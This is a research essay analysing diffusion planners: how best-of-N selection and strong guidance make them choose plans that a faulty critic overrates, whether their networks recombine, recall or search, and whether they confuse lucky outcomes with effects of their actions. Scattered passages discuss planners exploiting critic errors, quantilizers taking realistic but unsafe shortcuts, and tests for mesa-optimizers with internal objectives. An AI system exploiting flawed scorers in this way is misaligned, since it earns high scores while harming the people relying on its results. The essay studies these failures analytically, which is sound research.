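If guided sampling is a form of optimization, more selection should eventually produce plans that score well because of errors in the critic, as happens with ordinary search. Ki and colleagues observed this in the largest Maze2D maze when they varied $N$, the number of plans from which a critic picks the best. With one candidate, the planner often missed the good routes. With 500 or 5,000, it tended to choose plans that were unlike anything in the recordings and that the critic had scored too highly.

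The Prior Guidance paper compared average scores on four groups of tasks for different values of $N$, the number of candidate plans. Selection missed good plans when $N$ was too small and let in bad ones when it was too large. Prior Guidance matched or beat selection even at the best value of $N$.

Large batches cause trouble because they are more likely to contain a flawed plan that the critic overrates. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a glitch, such as a jump through a wall, and the critic mistakenly scores every such plan above all the others. The planner will then choose a plan with a glitch whenever the batch contains one.

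| Candidates | Selection applied | Chance of choosing a glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.2 bits | 4.9% |
| 500 | 7.5 bits | 39% |
| 5,000 | 10.8 bits | 99% |

The middle column uses the standard result that keeping the best of $N$ plans shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, if no two plans tie. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts this to bits. Every row uses the same denoiser and critic, so only the amount of selection changes.

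This meets the test for refuting the sampling claim, with one reservation. In Ki and colleagues' experiment, the code that kept the highest score was a search, so a defender could say that the search caused the problem, not the sampling. But pure sampling produces the same kind of failure when a fourth route is added to the earlier example. This route goes through a wall, has a prior probability of one in a million, and gets a score of 20 from a mistaken critic. An exact sampler chooses it about once in 22,000 plans at $\lambda = 5$, about once in 120 at $\lambda = 2$, and 92 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 1$.

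The change is abrupt because a plan's sampling weight depends exponentially on its score. A plan that is ten times less probable under the model needs only $2.3\lambda$ more points of return to be sampled as often. When $\lambda$ is small, a critic that overestimates a plan's return by 20 points can therefore offset a very low probability under the model.

Ki and colleagues mention a remedy for inflated scores that illustrates the difference between sampling and maximising. A system can draw one of the $N$ candidate plans at random, with weights that rise exponentially with the score, instead of keeping the highest-scoring plan. They note that this acts as a KL penalty and reduces the inflation. As $N$ grows, the draw approaches a sample from $q^*$ and the selection pressure levels off, whereas keeping the best plan selects more strongly with every extra candidate. The weighted draw adds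 a setting to tune, which is $\lambda$ under a different name.

Using a label to request a high return, as Decision Diffuser does, can fail in a different way. Ki and colleagues say that the method often generalises badly when the requested label differs from those in training, and then produces unreliable plans. In their collected results, Decision Diffuser averages 3.0 out of 100 in AntMaze. The label can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues got 50.6 there with the same kind of guidance in a better planner. Even so, a network can be given a high-return label without having learned well what a successful plan looks like, and the optimization then fails for lack of knowledge, much as in the video game example.

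### What staying near the data protects against

The prior limits how much conditioning or selection can raise the probability of a disastrous plan, a limit that a search with no prior lacks. Suppose an unguided planner produces a certain disastrous plan once in a million samples. If the user conditions on an outcome that one plan in 1,000 achieves, the probability of the disastrous plan can rise by a factor of at most 1,000, and only if that plan also achieves the outcome. Keeping the best of 50 plans can raise the probability by a factor of at most 50.

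The limit applies to each decision, though, and robots make many decisions. A planner that chooses among 50 plans before every action can make each action up to 50 times as likely as it would otherwise be. Over ten actions, a particular sequence could become up to $50^{10}$ times as likely, or nearly $10^{17}$. Actual planners will usually fall far below this worst case, but it means that staying close to the data at each step doesn't guarantee staying close over a whole run.

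The prior is most useful against plans that nobody has carried out, including many impossible ones, but it doesn't help against a harmful plan that is common in the recordings. A critic in the 2022 debate made this point about *quantilizers*, hypothetical systems that choose at random from the better-scoring actions a human might take. A human might build a dangerous optimizer, so a quantilizer might too. Similarly, if a robot arm's operators often reached over a safety barrier to save time, a reward for speed would favour recordings of them doing so, and the resulting plans would be realistic.

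Engineers who put planners on real robots combine the prior with rewards and constraints. Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, built a planner for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. A user can tell the robot to save energy, change its body height or respect new joint limits without retraining the denoiser. The researchers assume the recorded behaviour may be neither optimal nor within the limits. The planner's target distribution therefore has three factors: the prior, an exponential of the reward, and a term that is zero for any plan that breaks a limit.

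The denoising works like Diffuser's reward-guided loop, except that each step also corrects the plan to respect the limits, though it can enforce only limits that someone has specified. The planner denoises several candidates in parallel and keeps the one with the highest reward. Huang and colleagues present this as a generative alternative to solving an optimization problem at each step, but the final selection is a maximization, and they describe the earlier steps as optimizing the samples too.

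Huang and colleagues also change the prior. Their robot carries out its plans in simulation, and they train the denoiser further on the results, giving exponentially more weight to runs with higher returns. They keep only the best runs and mix in older data to preserve earlier experience. In an idealised version without this filtering and older data, each round multiplies the prior by the same exponential of the return, so ten rounds at $\lambda = 5$ have the same effect as one at $\lambda = 0.5$. In the three-route example, the shortcut's probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.04 after one round and to 0.98 after ten.

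After ten rounds, the planner would take the shortcut without guidance. Each round would stay close to the one before, and someone who compared the robot's behaviour only with its latest denoiser would measure almost no selection. The 6.4 bits would show up only in a comparison with the original recordings.

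## Whether the planner's network searches, recombines or recalls

Keeping the best of 50 plans is a search, but it happens in the code around the denoiser. It is harder to establish what the network itself does when it turns a noisy plan into a cleaner one. It might *search*, evaluating several courses of action and dropping the ones that don't work. It might *recombine*, joining pieces of different recordings into a route that nobody recorded. Or it might *recall*, reproducing a recording nearly unchanged.

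Suppose a planner is trained on one recording that goes from the kitchen to the hall and another that goes from the hall to the garage, then asked for a route from the kitchen to the garage. A network that only recalls recordings will fail, but one that recombines them can succeed because they meet in the hall. If the hall also has a door to a dead end, recombination may produce a route through that door, since each short stretch of the route resembles the training data. A network that searches should choose the other door, and adding an external search routine should do little to improve its plans. The same network might do different things on different tasks, so evidence from one planner doesn't settle the question for all planners.

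### Joining familiar pieces

Janner and colleagues observed recombination, which researchers call *stitching*, in Diffuser and counted it among the planner's main strengths. They trained a denoiser only on straight trajectories, and it produced V-shaped ones. A V-shaped plan followed one recorded line to the point where it crossed another, then turned onto the second.

Their explanation is again that local corrections spread along the plan over many denoising steps, which would mean the denoiser needs no overview of the route. Nearly every short stretch of a V looks like part of a straight line, so the denoiser treats it as familiar. If each column responded only to columns within five moments of it, a destination 100 moments away would need 20 denoising steps to affect the first move.

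Diffuser's type of network isn't local, which is a problem for this explanation. Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, found that in a U-Net, the design that Diffuser uses, the output for one moment can depend on the whole plan. They also found that planners built on a U-Net or a transformer, the two common choices, tend to copy their training trajectories.

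To measure copying, they reduced each run to the set of subtasks it completed, such as the junctions it passed in a maze. They counted a run as memorised if a single training trajectory contained all of its subtasks. Otherwise the planner must have combined at least two training trajectories. Their tasks also included stacking blocks in new orders and moving blocks between plates. Most tasks had training sets of 50 to 1,000 trajectories.

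They then built Eq-Net, which is local by design and *shift equivariant*, meaning that it treats a movement the same way whether it comes early or late in the plan. To separate the two properties, they compared it with an Eq-Net that received position labels and a U-Net trained on randomly shifted trajectories. The table shows how these networks did in a maze when given start and goal pairs that the training data had not covered.

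| Network | Local | Shift equivariant | Completion | Different routes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | no | no | 0% | 0 |
| U-Net, shifted training data | no | roughly | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Eq-Net with position labels | yes | no | 13.4% | 11.2 |
| Eq-Net | yes | yes | 83.8% | 116.8 |

A test on a real robot arm gave a similar result. The training trajectories showed the arm picking up and placing a cube within each of two areas, and one movement connecting the areas. When the task was to carry the cube from one area to the other, Eq-Net succeeded 77 per cent of the time, while the U-Net and the transformer never did.

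This is good evidence for recombination and against search, at least in these networks. Eq-Net did best by a wide margin, although it is the network least able to search over whole routes. Each of its outputs depends only on nearby moments, so a single pass cannot compare two complete routes or even check that one reaches the exit. The U-Net can draw on the whole plan at once, and it seems to have used this ability to recognise which recording it was in.

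Small datasets partly explain that. When Clark and Shkurti enlarged the maze dataset, all three types of network learned to combine recordings, though Eq-Net needed far less data. They also measured how strongly the output for the middle of the plan responded to small changes elsewhere in the plan. With 10,000 training trajectories instead of 10, the U-Net and the transformer became more local too, mainly in the later denoising steps. This may explain how Diffuser produced its V-shaped plans with a network that isn't local by design. Adding denoising steps made runs more likely to complete the task but no more original. If the extra steps had gone into exploring alternatives, the runs would probably have become more original too.

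Researchers can also stitch trajectories together before training. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) describes a planner that failed on routes its recordings did not cover. The researchers joined recordings into longer and more varied trajectories, without using any reward, and trained the planner on those. It then generalised much better to unseen tasks. It is hard to credit the denoiser with the stitching here.

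### Journeys longer than any recording

A cleaner way to rule out recall is to train a planner on short trips and test it on long ones. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this with a planner called CompDiffuser in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*. Their main tests used mazes from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data. No recorded trip covered more than four blocks of the maze, while some test trips required up to 30.

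CompDiffuser treats a long plan as a chain of overlapping chunks, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_K$, running from a start $s$ to a goal $g$:

$$p(\tau \mid s, g) \propto p(\tau_1 \mid s, \tau_2)\left[\prod_{k=2}^{K-1} p(\tau_k \mid \tau_{k-1}, \tau_{k+1})\right] p(\tau_K \mid \tau_{K-1}, g)$$

One denoiser learns all of these factors from short recordings. In training it removes the noise from one chunk while receiving the noisy edges of the chunks on either side, or the start or goal if the chunk is at the end of the chain. To make a plan, CompDiffuser does the following:

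1. Choose the number of chunks and fill them all with noise.
2. Remove a little noise from the first chunk, given the start and the second chunk.
3. Do the same for each later chunk in turn, using the newly cleaned version of the chunk before it and the noisier version of the chunk after it. The last chunk also receives the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone, then blend the overlaps into one path.

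No factor in the formula contains both the start and the goal, so the denoiser never handles a whole route. Information about the goal moves backwards one chunk at a time as denoising proceeds. The table compares the planner's success rates in the largest mazes with those of another diffusion method that joins chunks and the best of six imitation-learning and offline reinforcement-learning methods.

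| Body moving through the maze | CompDiffuser | Other chunk-joining method | Best non-diffusion method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 68% | 29% | 50% |
| Four-legged robot | 65% | 20% | 21% |
| Humanoid | 67% | 5% | 12% |

CompDiffuser succeeded every time on a separate set of three dot mazes, where each recording stayed within one region and neighbouring regions overlapped by one block. Decision Diffuser, which denoises the whole plan as one piece, scored 0, 30 and 0 per cent.

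The most purposeful-looking result comes from a task in which the four-legged robot has to move a football to a target. Some recordings show the robot walking without the ball and others show it dribbling. CompDiffuser produced plans in which the robot crossed the maze to the ball and then dribbled it to the target. The planner can get this sequence by making adjacent chunks fit, because a chunk of dribbling has to begin with the robot at the ball. So the planner need not have sent the robot to the ball in order to move it, although someone watching would naturally describe the plan that way.

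The weaknesses also look like those of recombination. Someone must choose the number of chunks, and if they choose too many, the path goes back and forth to use up the spare states. Luo and colleagues warn that errors can build up along a long chain and make the plan infeasible. In the largest maze, the four-legged robot's success rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent when it could not replan after losing track of its path. When Clark and Shkurti ran CompDiffuser in their own maze, poor joins between chunks led the dot into obstacles.

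*Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) traces some of these failures to the mathematics of joining chunks. Common methods, such as averaging the overlap or overwriting one side of it, ignore how the inside of a chunk should change when its edges do. As a result, the combined denoising steps generally don't follow the slope of any single probability distribution over whole trajectories. This also limits the argument that guided sampling solves an optimization problem, because that argument assumes such a distribution. A plan joined this way can be plausible in each short stretch without being a sample from any distribution the planner has learned over whole trajectories.

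### Signs of looking ahead

Local fitting can't fully explain how diffusion planners work, because Diffusion Veteran, one of the strongest planners on the older D4RL benchmark, relies on long-range connections. Lu and colleagues found that it did better in eight of nine tasks with a transformer as its denoiser than with a U-Net of similar size. A transformer computes *attention weights*, which set how much each part of the input contributes to revising another part. In the kitchen task, the transformer's first layer gave more weight to distant moments in the plan than to near ones.

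The typical link also spanned almost the same length of time whether the planner generated every state (about 25 states) or only every fourth state (about six). So the network had apparently learned something about the timing of the task rather than a fixed spacing in the array.

The patterns don't really support calling this foresight. Across tasks, some links ran to a fixed number of steps *earlier* in the plan, and others ran to particular key moments. A network reproducing a familiar routine could use both kinds. Attention weights also show where information comes from, not what the network does with it, and Lu and colleagues say that understanding attention's role will need in-depth study. They found that a one-layer transformer was enough only in the simplest maze, but this too fits any of the three hypotheses.

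Lu and colleagues' preference for a transformer doesn't necessarily contradict Clark and Shkurti's results, because the two groups measured different things. Lu and colleagues scored reward, which a planner can often earn by accurately reproducing good recordings, while Clark and Shkurti scored success on combinations missing from the data.

Chess is a better test of lookahead, because good play depends on it and strong search programs exist for comparison. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a chess player called DiffuSearch, which is trained with *discrete diffusion*. Chess positions and moves are symbols rather than numbers, so this method blanks out symbols instead of adding Gaussian noise, and the network learns to restore them.

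Each training example starts with a position from a real game, followed by the best move according to Stockfish, a very strong search program, then the resulting position, then Stockfish's best reply, and so on for four moves. The network is given the starting position and fills in the rest over 20 denoising steps. At each step, DiffuSearch keeps the symbols predicted with the highest confidence and blanks out the others again. It then plays only the first move of the finished line.

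Ye and colleagues compared it with networks of the same basic design. One predicted only the next move. Another used Monte Carlo tree search, with 100 simulated lines of play per move. All of them were trained on Stockfish's output. Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, was calculated from games among the programs.

| Player | Elo, 10,000 training games | Puzzles solved | Elo, 100,000 training games | Puzzles solved |
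|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move only | 1075 | 4.0% | 1467 | 20.8% |
| With tree search | 1186 | 6.9% | 1469 | 20.7% |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 39.5% | 1995 | 58.5% |

The tree search in this comparison was weak. It added 111 points with the smaller dataset and only two with the larger one, and Ye and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated in its network for judging positions. Stockfish itself was rated 2689 with a short time limit. Beating this tree search therefore doesn't show that DiffuSearch was searching.

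The comparison with step-by-step prediction is more useful. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary left-to-right network on the same four-move lines, and it matched Stockfish's move 27.4 per cent of the time, against 41.3 per cent for DiffuSearch. The left-to-right network must choose its first move before generating the consequences, while DiffuSearch can fill in both together. This result counts against the architecture claim, but settling the matter would require a test with a changing goal.

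Ye and colleagues call what DiffuSearch does *implicit search*, and some of their evidence supports this. DiffuSearch's accuracy rose as they added layers and lengthened the predicted line of moves, whereas their tree search stopped improving after about 50 simulations. In one puzzle, DiffuSearch gave up a rook to set up a later checkmate. The network that predicted only the next move played directly for checkmate and did not account for a counterattack by the opponent's queen.

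But another of their experiments suggests that good later moves matter much less than they should if the network is searching. The researchers varied the quality of the future moves in the training data but always used Stockfish's choice for the first move.

| What followed the first move in training | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
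| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

About nine-tenths of the improvement remained when the later moves were random. A player who searches considers how a good opponent would reply, and random replies give very little information about that. A simpler explanation is that predicting positions taught the network how moves change the board, and this knowledge improved its choice of first move. Training on moves without positions reduced accuracy to 15.1 per cent, which also fits this explanation.

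DiffuSearch seems to model consequences, which is more than recall, but it is less clear that it compares different lines of play. Each run fills in one line, and the later parts are often wrong. By the fourth move, only about half of the predicted moves were legal, compared with about 1.6 per cent for random guessing.

### What an outside search adds

If a denoiser already searched well, a search routine wrapped around it should add little. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* describes a planner that can be used to check this fairly directly. The planner divides a plan into a few sections, five for a 500-step plan in one experiment, and gives the earlier sections less noise so that they take shape first. It then builds a tree in which each branch adds one section, denoised with a chosen strength of guidance towards the goal, which can be zero. After adding a section, it quickly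 fills in the rest of the plan, scores the result and passes the score back up the tree. It explores promising branches more, and can return to an earlier section when a later one goes badly.

The table shows success rates in the largest mazes, this time with recordings of long journeys.

| Planner | Dot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, one plan | 0% | 0% |
| Diffuser, best of many random plans | 4% | 4% |
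| Earlier sections denoised first, no tree | 50% | 24% |
| Tree search | 100% | 94% |

The best-of-many version of Diffuser used about as many denoising steps as the tree search, so extra computation doesn't explain the gap. Branching alone doesn't explain it either. The tree search did better because it could abandon a bad beginning, whereas a greedy version that kept the best option at each branch and never went back scored zero in the largest dot maze.

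The order of denoising also mattered. In a separate comparison in the same maze, the researchers tested the planner with and without the tree, and with and without the schedule that denoises early sections first. The success rate was 8 per cent with neither, 18 per cent with only the tree, 34 per cent with only the schedule and 100 per cent with both.

These gains suggest that the denoiser has learned the corridors well enough but often fails, on its own, to combine them into a working route. The successful plans still came from the denoiser, so it could produce the necessary pieces, but an outside routine had to find which combination reached the target. The denoiser could still be doing a weak internal search, since chess programs that search a few moves ahead also benefit from searching further. But a network that could reliably compare routes in these mazes would not have gained so much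 from the tree search.

A similar weakness appears when a robot arm has to move several cubes. Diffuser succeeded in 12 per cent of two-cube tasks. Planning the whole task at once tended to mix up the movements of different cubes, even with tree search, which reached only 22 per cent. The rate rose to 50 per cent when the planner also replanned during the task. The tree search had extra help here, because its branches explicitly chose which cube to move next instead of leaving that choice to the denoiser.

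### Looking for an optimizer in the weights

None of these results shows a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it, which is a trained network that runs its own search, guided by its own objective. Eq-Net and CompDiffuser fit neighbouring pieces together, and their denoisers never evaluate a complete long route. In the tree-search planner, a programmer wrote the code for both the search and the score.

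The whole sampler can arguably be described as a kind of search, because its denoising loop keeps revising a candidate plan until the parts fit together. But the repetition comes from the sampler's code, and the user chooses the endpoints. The evidence suggests only that the network's weights encode which movements go together.

DiffuSearch is the most plausible candidate for a planner whose network searches, since the network has several layers in which a predicted reply could change the choice of move. Its training data can't show whether it does, because Stockfish found the moves in that data by searching, and a network can learn to produce the results of a search without learning to search.

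These experiments found no mesa-optimizer, but this is weak evidence that there isn't one, because none of them tested for an internal objective. Attention weights and measurements of locality show which parts of a plan affect which others, but not whether the network represents the exit as a goal or evaluates and discards routes. Arghal and colleagues' method of recovering a rough map from a language model's activity could help test whether a maze planner represents the exit as a goal.

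Chess would probably be easier for the second. An experimenter could look for positions where DiffuSearch favours a tempting move early in the denoising, then drops it as a strong reply emerges. If erasing the reply from the network's internal activity brought the tempting move back, the network would have been rejecting the move because of where it led. If this happened across many unfamiliar positions, it would be much harder to deny that the network was searching.

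## Whether the planner chooses what causes success or only imagines success

Even a network that compared routes perfectly would act badly if its plans assumed good luck. A goal-directed agent chooses an action for its likely effects. A model conditioned on a high return instead generates futures in which the return was high, sometimes by chance.

Suppose a robot has two possible actions, equally common in its recordings. The safe action always gives a return of 60. The gamble gives a return of 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. No recording of the safe action shows a return of 100, so a planner asked for a return of 100 always chooses the gamble. Every plan it makes shows a return of 100, but the robot's average return is 10.

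Exponential weighting, which Diffuser uses for reward, has a milder form of the same problem. Winning gambles are ten times rarer than safe trajectories, but if the weight is $e^{0.1R}$, where $R$ is the return, each counts about 55 times as much, so the planner gambles about 85 per cent of the time. With the weaker weight $e^{0.01R}$, it gambles about 39 per cent of the time.

| How reward affects the plans | Gamble chosen | Average return in the plans | Average return earned |
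|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 35 | 35 |
| Weight $e^{0.01R}$ | 39% | 46 | 40 |
| Weight $e^{0.1R}$ | 85% | 94 | 18 |
| Conditioned on a return of 100 | 100% | 100 | 10 |

Weak guidance helps a little here, but strong guidance makes the plans look better while the robot does worse.

Guided sampling optimizes over whole trajectories, and a trajectory includes the outcome of the gamble as well as the decision to take it. The solution therefore shifts the odds of the gamble, which no robot can do. If the planner may change only the probabilities of its actions, the solution weights each action by its average return:

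$$q(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]} \quad\text{instead of}\quad q(a) \propto p(a)\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\mid a\right]$$

Here $p(a)$ is how common the action is in the recordings, and $\beta$ is the strength of the weighting. The corrected planner gambles less than 1 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 38 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.01$. The second figure is almost the same as before, so the error matters mainly when guidance is strong.

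Whether a planner with a critic makes this mistake depends on whether its planned states reveal the gamble's outcome. If they don't, a critic trained by squared error can learn only the average, 10, and will score the safe action higher. If the plan shows the robot holding the prize, the critic can score that plan 100. One unguided plan in 20 shows a win, so a planner that keeps the best of 50 such plans would then gamble 92 per cent of the time.

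Janner and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the current state and action completely determine the next state. If they do, actions that once earned a high return from a given state will earn it again from the same state. Paster, McIlraith and Ba point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that most standard benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, including the simulated locomotion tasks, are deterministic or nearly so. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a planner picks actions for their effects.

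### Treating one's own action as evidence

A model can make a similar mistake even when nothing random happens after it acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on where the prize was, learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize. When the model has to act, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty.

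The expert's choice really was evidence of where the prize was, because the expert knew. The model's own choice is not. To correct the prediction, Ortega and colleagues treat the model's action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which means that the action was set without regard to the prize's location $\theta$:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

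*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) had already proposed that an agent should update its beliefs without treating its own past actions as evidence.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An imperfect expert picks the best one 60 per cent of the time. The imitator knows how such an expert behaves but not which machine is best. Over 20 rounds, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence tended to repeat them and settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions picked the best machine in 14 of the 15 final rounds across three runs. These six runs are only an illustration, not a proper experiment, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them.

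The same problem arises in planning towards a goal. Choosing a goal is an action, so a model that conditions on the goal picks up false information about whatever is hidden. If someone fixes the last column of a plan at "holding the prize", the planner will fill in the earlier columns with a walk to one of the boxes and place the prize in that box as part of the plan.

More recordings do not fix this, because they never show what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert reveals what they would have done at each point, and penalising the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. This requires an available expert, and they left open how to get the same result from recordings alone. They also say that the problem is negligible when the observations reveal the hidden facts, as a camera would if it could see into the boxes.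 That probably covers block stacking, where the planner has the positions of all the blocks.

### Asking only for what actions can deliver

Paster and colleagues studied models of this kind, which imitate the actions in recordings with a given outcome. They proved that, even with unlimited data and perfect learning, such a model reliably achieves an outcome only if knowing the outcome doesn't make the world's response to the actions easier to predict. A return of 100 in the gamble fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble won.

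Conditioning a model on a modest return can still lead it to choose a losing action. In the paper's gambling task, one action always pays 1, while another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A model conditioned on a return of 1 takes the losing action a third of the time and averages a return of −0.17.

Their remedy, ESPER, changes what the user asks for:

1. A network sorts the recordings into groups. Training rewards it when the group helps to predict the actions taken, and penalises it when the group helps to predict what the world does next.
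2. A second network learns the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns to imitate the actions, with the group's average return as its label in place of the return each recording happened to earn.

In the example with 60 and 100, the gambles would form one group, labelled 10, and the safe actions would form another, labelled 60. A user who asked for the highest label would get the safe action.

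Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return, and with CQL, which uses a critic. They tested all three on the gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 per cent chance of not playing in the rightmost column, and some of the recordings came from a player who always played there. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, the model earned a return of 1 for making a 128 tile. The best possible average return is 1 in all three tasks.

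| Task | Asked for a return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

For Connect Four, the paper's text puts the return-conditioned model at no more than 0.2, but its table lists 0.80. In the game 2048, using all five million frames of data instead of 5 per cent of them made no difference to the return-conditioned model. CQL's perfect score at gambling is expected, because a critic that learns the average return of each action has already averaged over the luck.

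Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, impose a similar condition more directly. Their model learns a summary $z$ of what happens in the rest of a recording and imitates actions given that summary. The summary may contain information about later actions, but not about chance:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

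MI stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. To act, the model samples many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the return the policy will actually earn, provided learning is perfect and the recordings match the environment.

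They also criticised ESPER for labelling groups only by their average return, which can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average return, and for not accounting for random rewards.

Yang and colleagues' simplest test has two slot machines. In one version, the better machine pays out 90 per cent of the time but accounts for only 10 per cent of the recorded plays, while the worse one pays out 10 per cent of the time and accounts for the rest. Each machine therefore supplies half of the recorded wins, so a model asked for a win chooses each machine half the time and wins 50 per cent of its plays. With 1,000 recorded plays, their method came close to the best possible result at every setting they tried.

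On FrozenLake, a grid where the player sometimes slips sideways, the new method did about as well as Decision Transformer when 30 per cent of the recorded actions were random. At 70 per cent, the new method still performed reasonably well, while Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain imitation. The new method also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated bodies with noise added to their motor commands, most clearly on harder ones such as a humanoid.

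Both remedies were designed for models that predict one action at a time, and these experiments don't show how well they would work in a diffusion planner. An engineer could presumably train Decision Diffuser on ESPER's labels instead of the actual returns. Yang and colleagues' method might be a worse fit, since they concede that it is poor at stitching, which is one of the main attractions of diffusion planners.

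### Flawed plans are a different problem from lucky ones

*Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) addresses randomness inside the planner. Some of the plans the planner generates are impossible to carry out. In one maze test, 5 of Diffuser's 64 plans went through a wall.

Feng and colleagues' method chooses the robot's next state by a kind of vote among plans. It merges plans that pass through similar states into the branches of a tree, including plans left over from earlier moments. The robot then heads for the next state with the most weight, and the method discards the branches that no longer apply. Feng and colleagues assume that flaws arise independently and affect fewer than half of the planned states. By their bound, if 35 per cent of the states are flawed and the method uses 60 plans, the planner picks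 a flawed state less than 1 per cent of the time.

The vote improved Diffuser's average score in every group of tasks, with no retraining.

| Tasks | Diffuser | With the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, one target | 119.5 | 126.2 |
| Maze, new target each episode | 129.4 | 136.2 |
| Block stacking | 51.4 | 60.2 |
| Locomotion | 77.5 | 81.3 |

The vote also made rougher plans usable. On one hopping task, it let the planner use only 6 denoising steps instead of 20. This cut the time per action from 1.68 to 0.55 seconds, and the planner still scored higher than the original Diffuser.

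None of this protects against plans that depend on luck in the world. With the weight $e^{0.1R}$, 85 per cent of the plans in the earlier example gamble, so a vote among many of them would almost always choose the gamble, whereas with $e^{0.01R}$ it would almost always choose the safe action. Voting filters out errors that arise separately in each plan, but the optimism in these plans comes from the weighting, which affects every plan.

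*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) also assumes that the state and action determine what happens next. Its planner first generates varied plans by pushing them apart, then refines parts of them towards the user's objective. This helps when the best outcome is off the obvious route, such as gold hidden away from the shortest path through a maze. But when outcomes depend partly on chance, a wider search for high-scoring plans would also be more likely to find plans that succeed only by luck.

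### What replanning can repair

Replanning after each observation recovers some of the lost reward. Suppose the gamble is a short corridor whose door is open one day in ten, and the safe action is a longer route. If the robot finds the door shut, it can turn back and take the long route, earning 40 for arriving late instead of the 60 it would have earned by going that way from the start. This raises the average reward for trying the corridor first from 10 to 46, which is still below 60 because the robot has to walk to the door to find out whether it is open. If the next plan is based only on the robot's position, with no record of the shut door, the planner may send the robot back to it.

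Replanning doesn't help when the bad outcome is irreversible and comes without warning. For example, a robot might have to choose between a ledge ten steps long, with a 5 per cent chance of falling at each step, and a safe path around it. Recordings in which the robot reaches the other side contain no falls, so a planner conditioned on getting across treats the ledge as safe. Each new plan shows a successful crossing, since nothing goes wrong until the robot falls. It falls on about 40 per cent of its attempts to cross the ledge.

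The experiments with action predictors support this. In Paster and colleagues' games, the return-conditioned model observed the board before every move and still did much worse than ESPER. Ortega and colleagues' deluded imitator observed every payout but kept returning to the wrong slot machine.

### Whether different effects would lead to different actions

A system that chooses an action for its effects would choose differently if those effects were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent by this property.

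Their example is a mouse on ice, with a square on each side. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so heading right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it will head left instead. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not change if the pipe gets wider.

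The system must be able to learn of the change before it settles on a policy, so whether it counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it behaves the same way after an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, they count the training process in ordinary reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces once the weights are frozen.

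For a diffusion planner, one can change the goal, change the dynamics, or retrain the denoiser after such a change.

When the target in a maze moves, Diffuser plans a route to the new position only if someone enters that position in the last column of the plan. Otherwise, the dot goes to the old position. The planner and the person who sets the target together adapt to the change, while the denoiser's weights stay the same. Jeon and colleagues' planner accepts more forms of goal, because it can use new scoring functions without retraining the denoiser, but someone still has to supply those functions.

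A change in the dynamics is closer to what Kenton and colleagues mean. Suppose a builder puts a new wall across a corridor. The denoiser learned the corridors from old recordings, and the dot can't see walls, so the planner keeps generating routes through the new one. Replanning helps little because each new plan relies on the same outdated knowledge. According to Jeon and colleagues, another diffusion method, D-MPC, can adapt to changed dynamics, but by further training on a few expert demonstrations. On this definition, the frozen planner is not an agent with respect to the layout of the maze, even if it moves purposefully.

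Retraining on recordings from the altered maze should make the planner avoid the wall. The larger system that includes training therefore qualifies as an agent, much as with the thermostat. In offline training, someone has to collect the new recordings, so people do part of the adapting.

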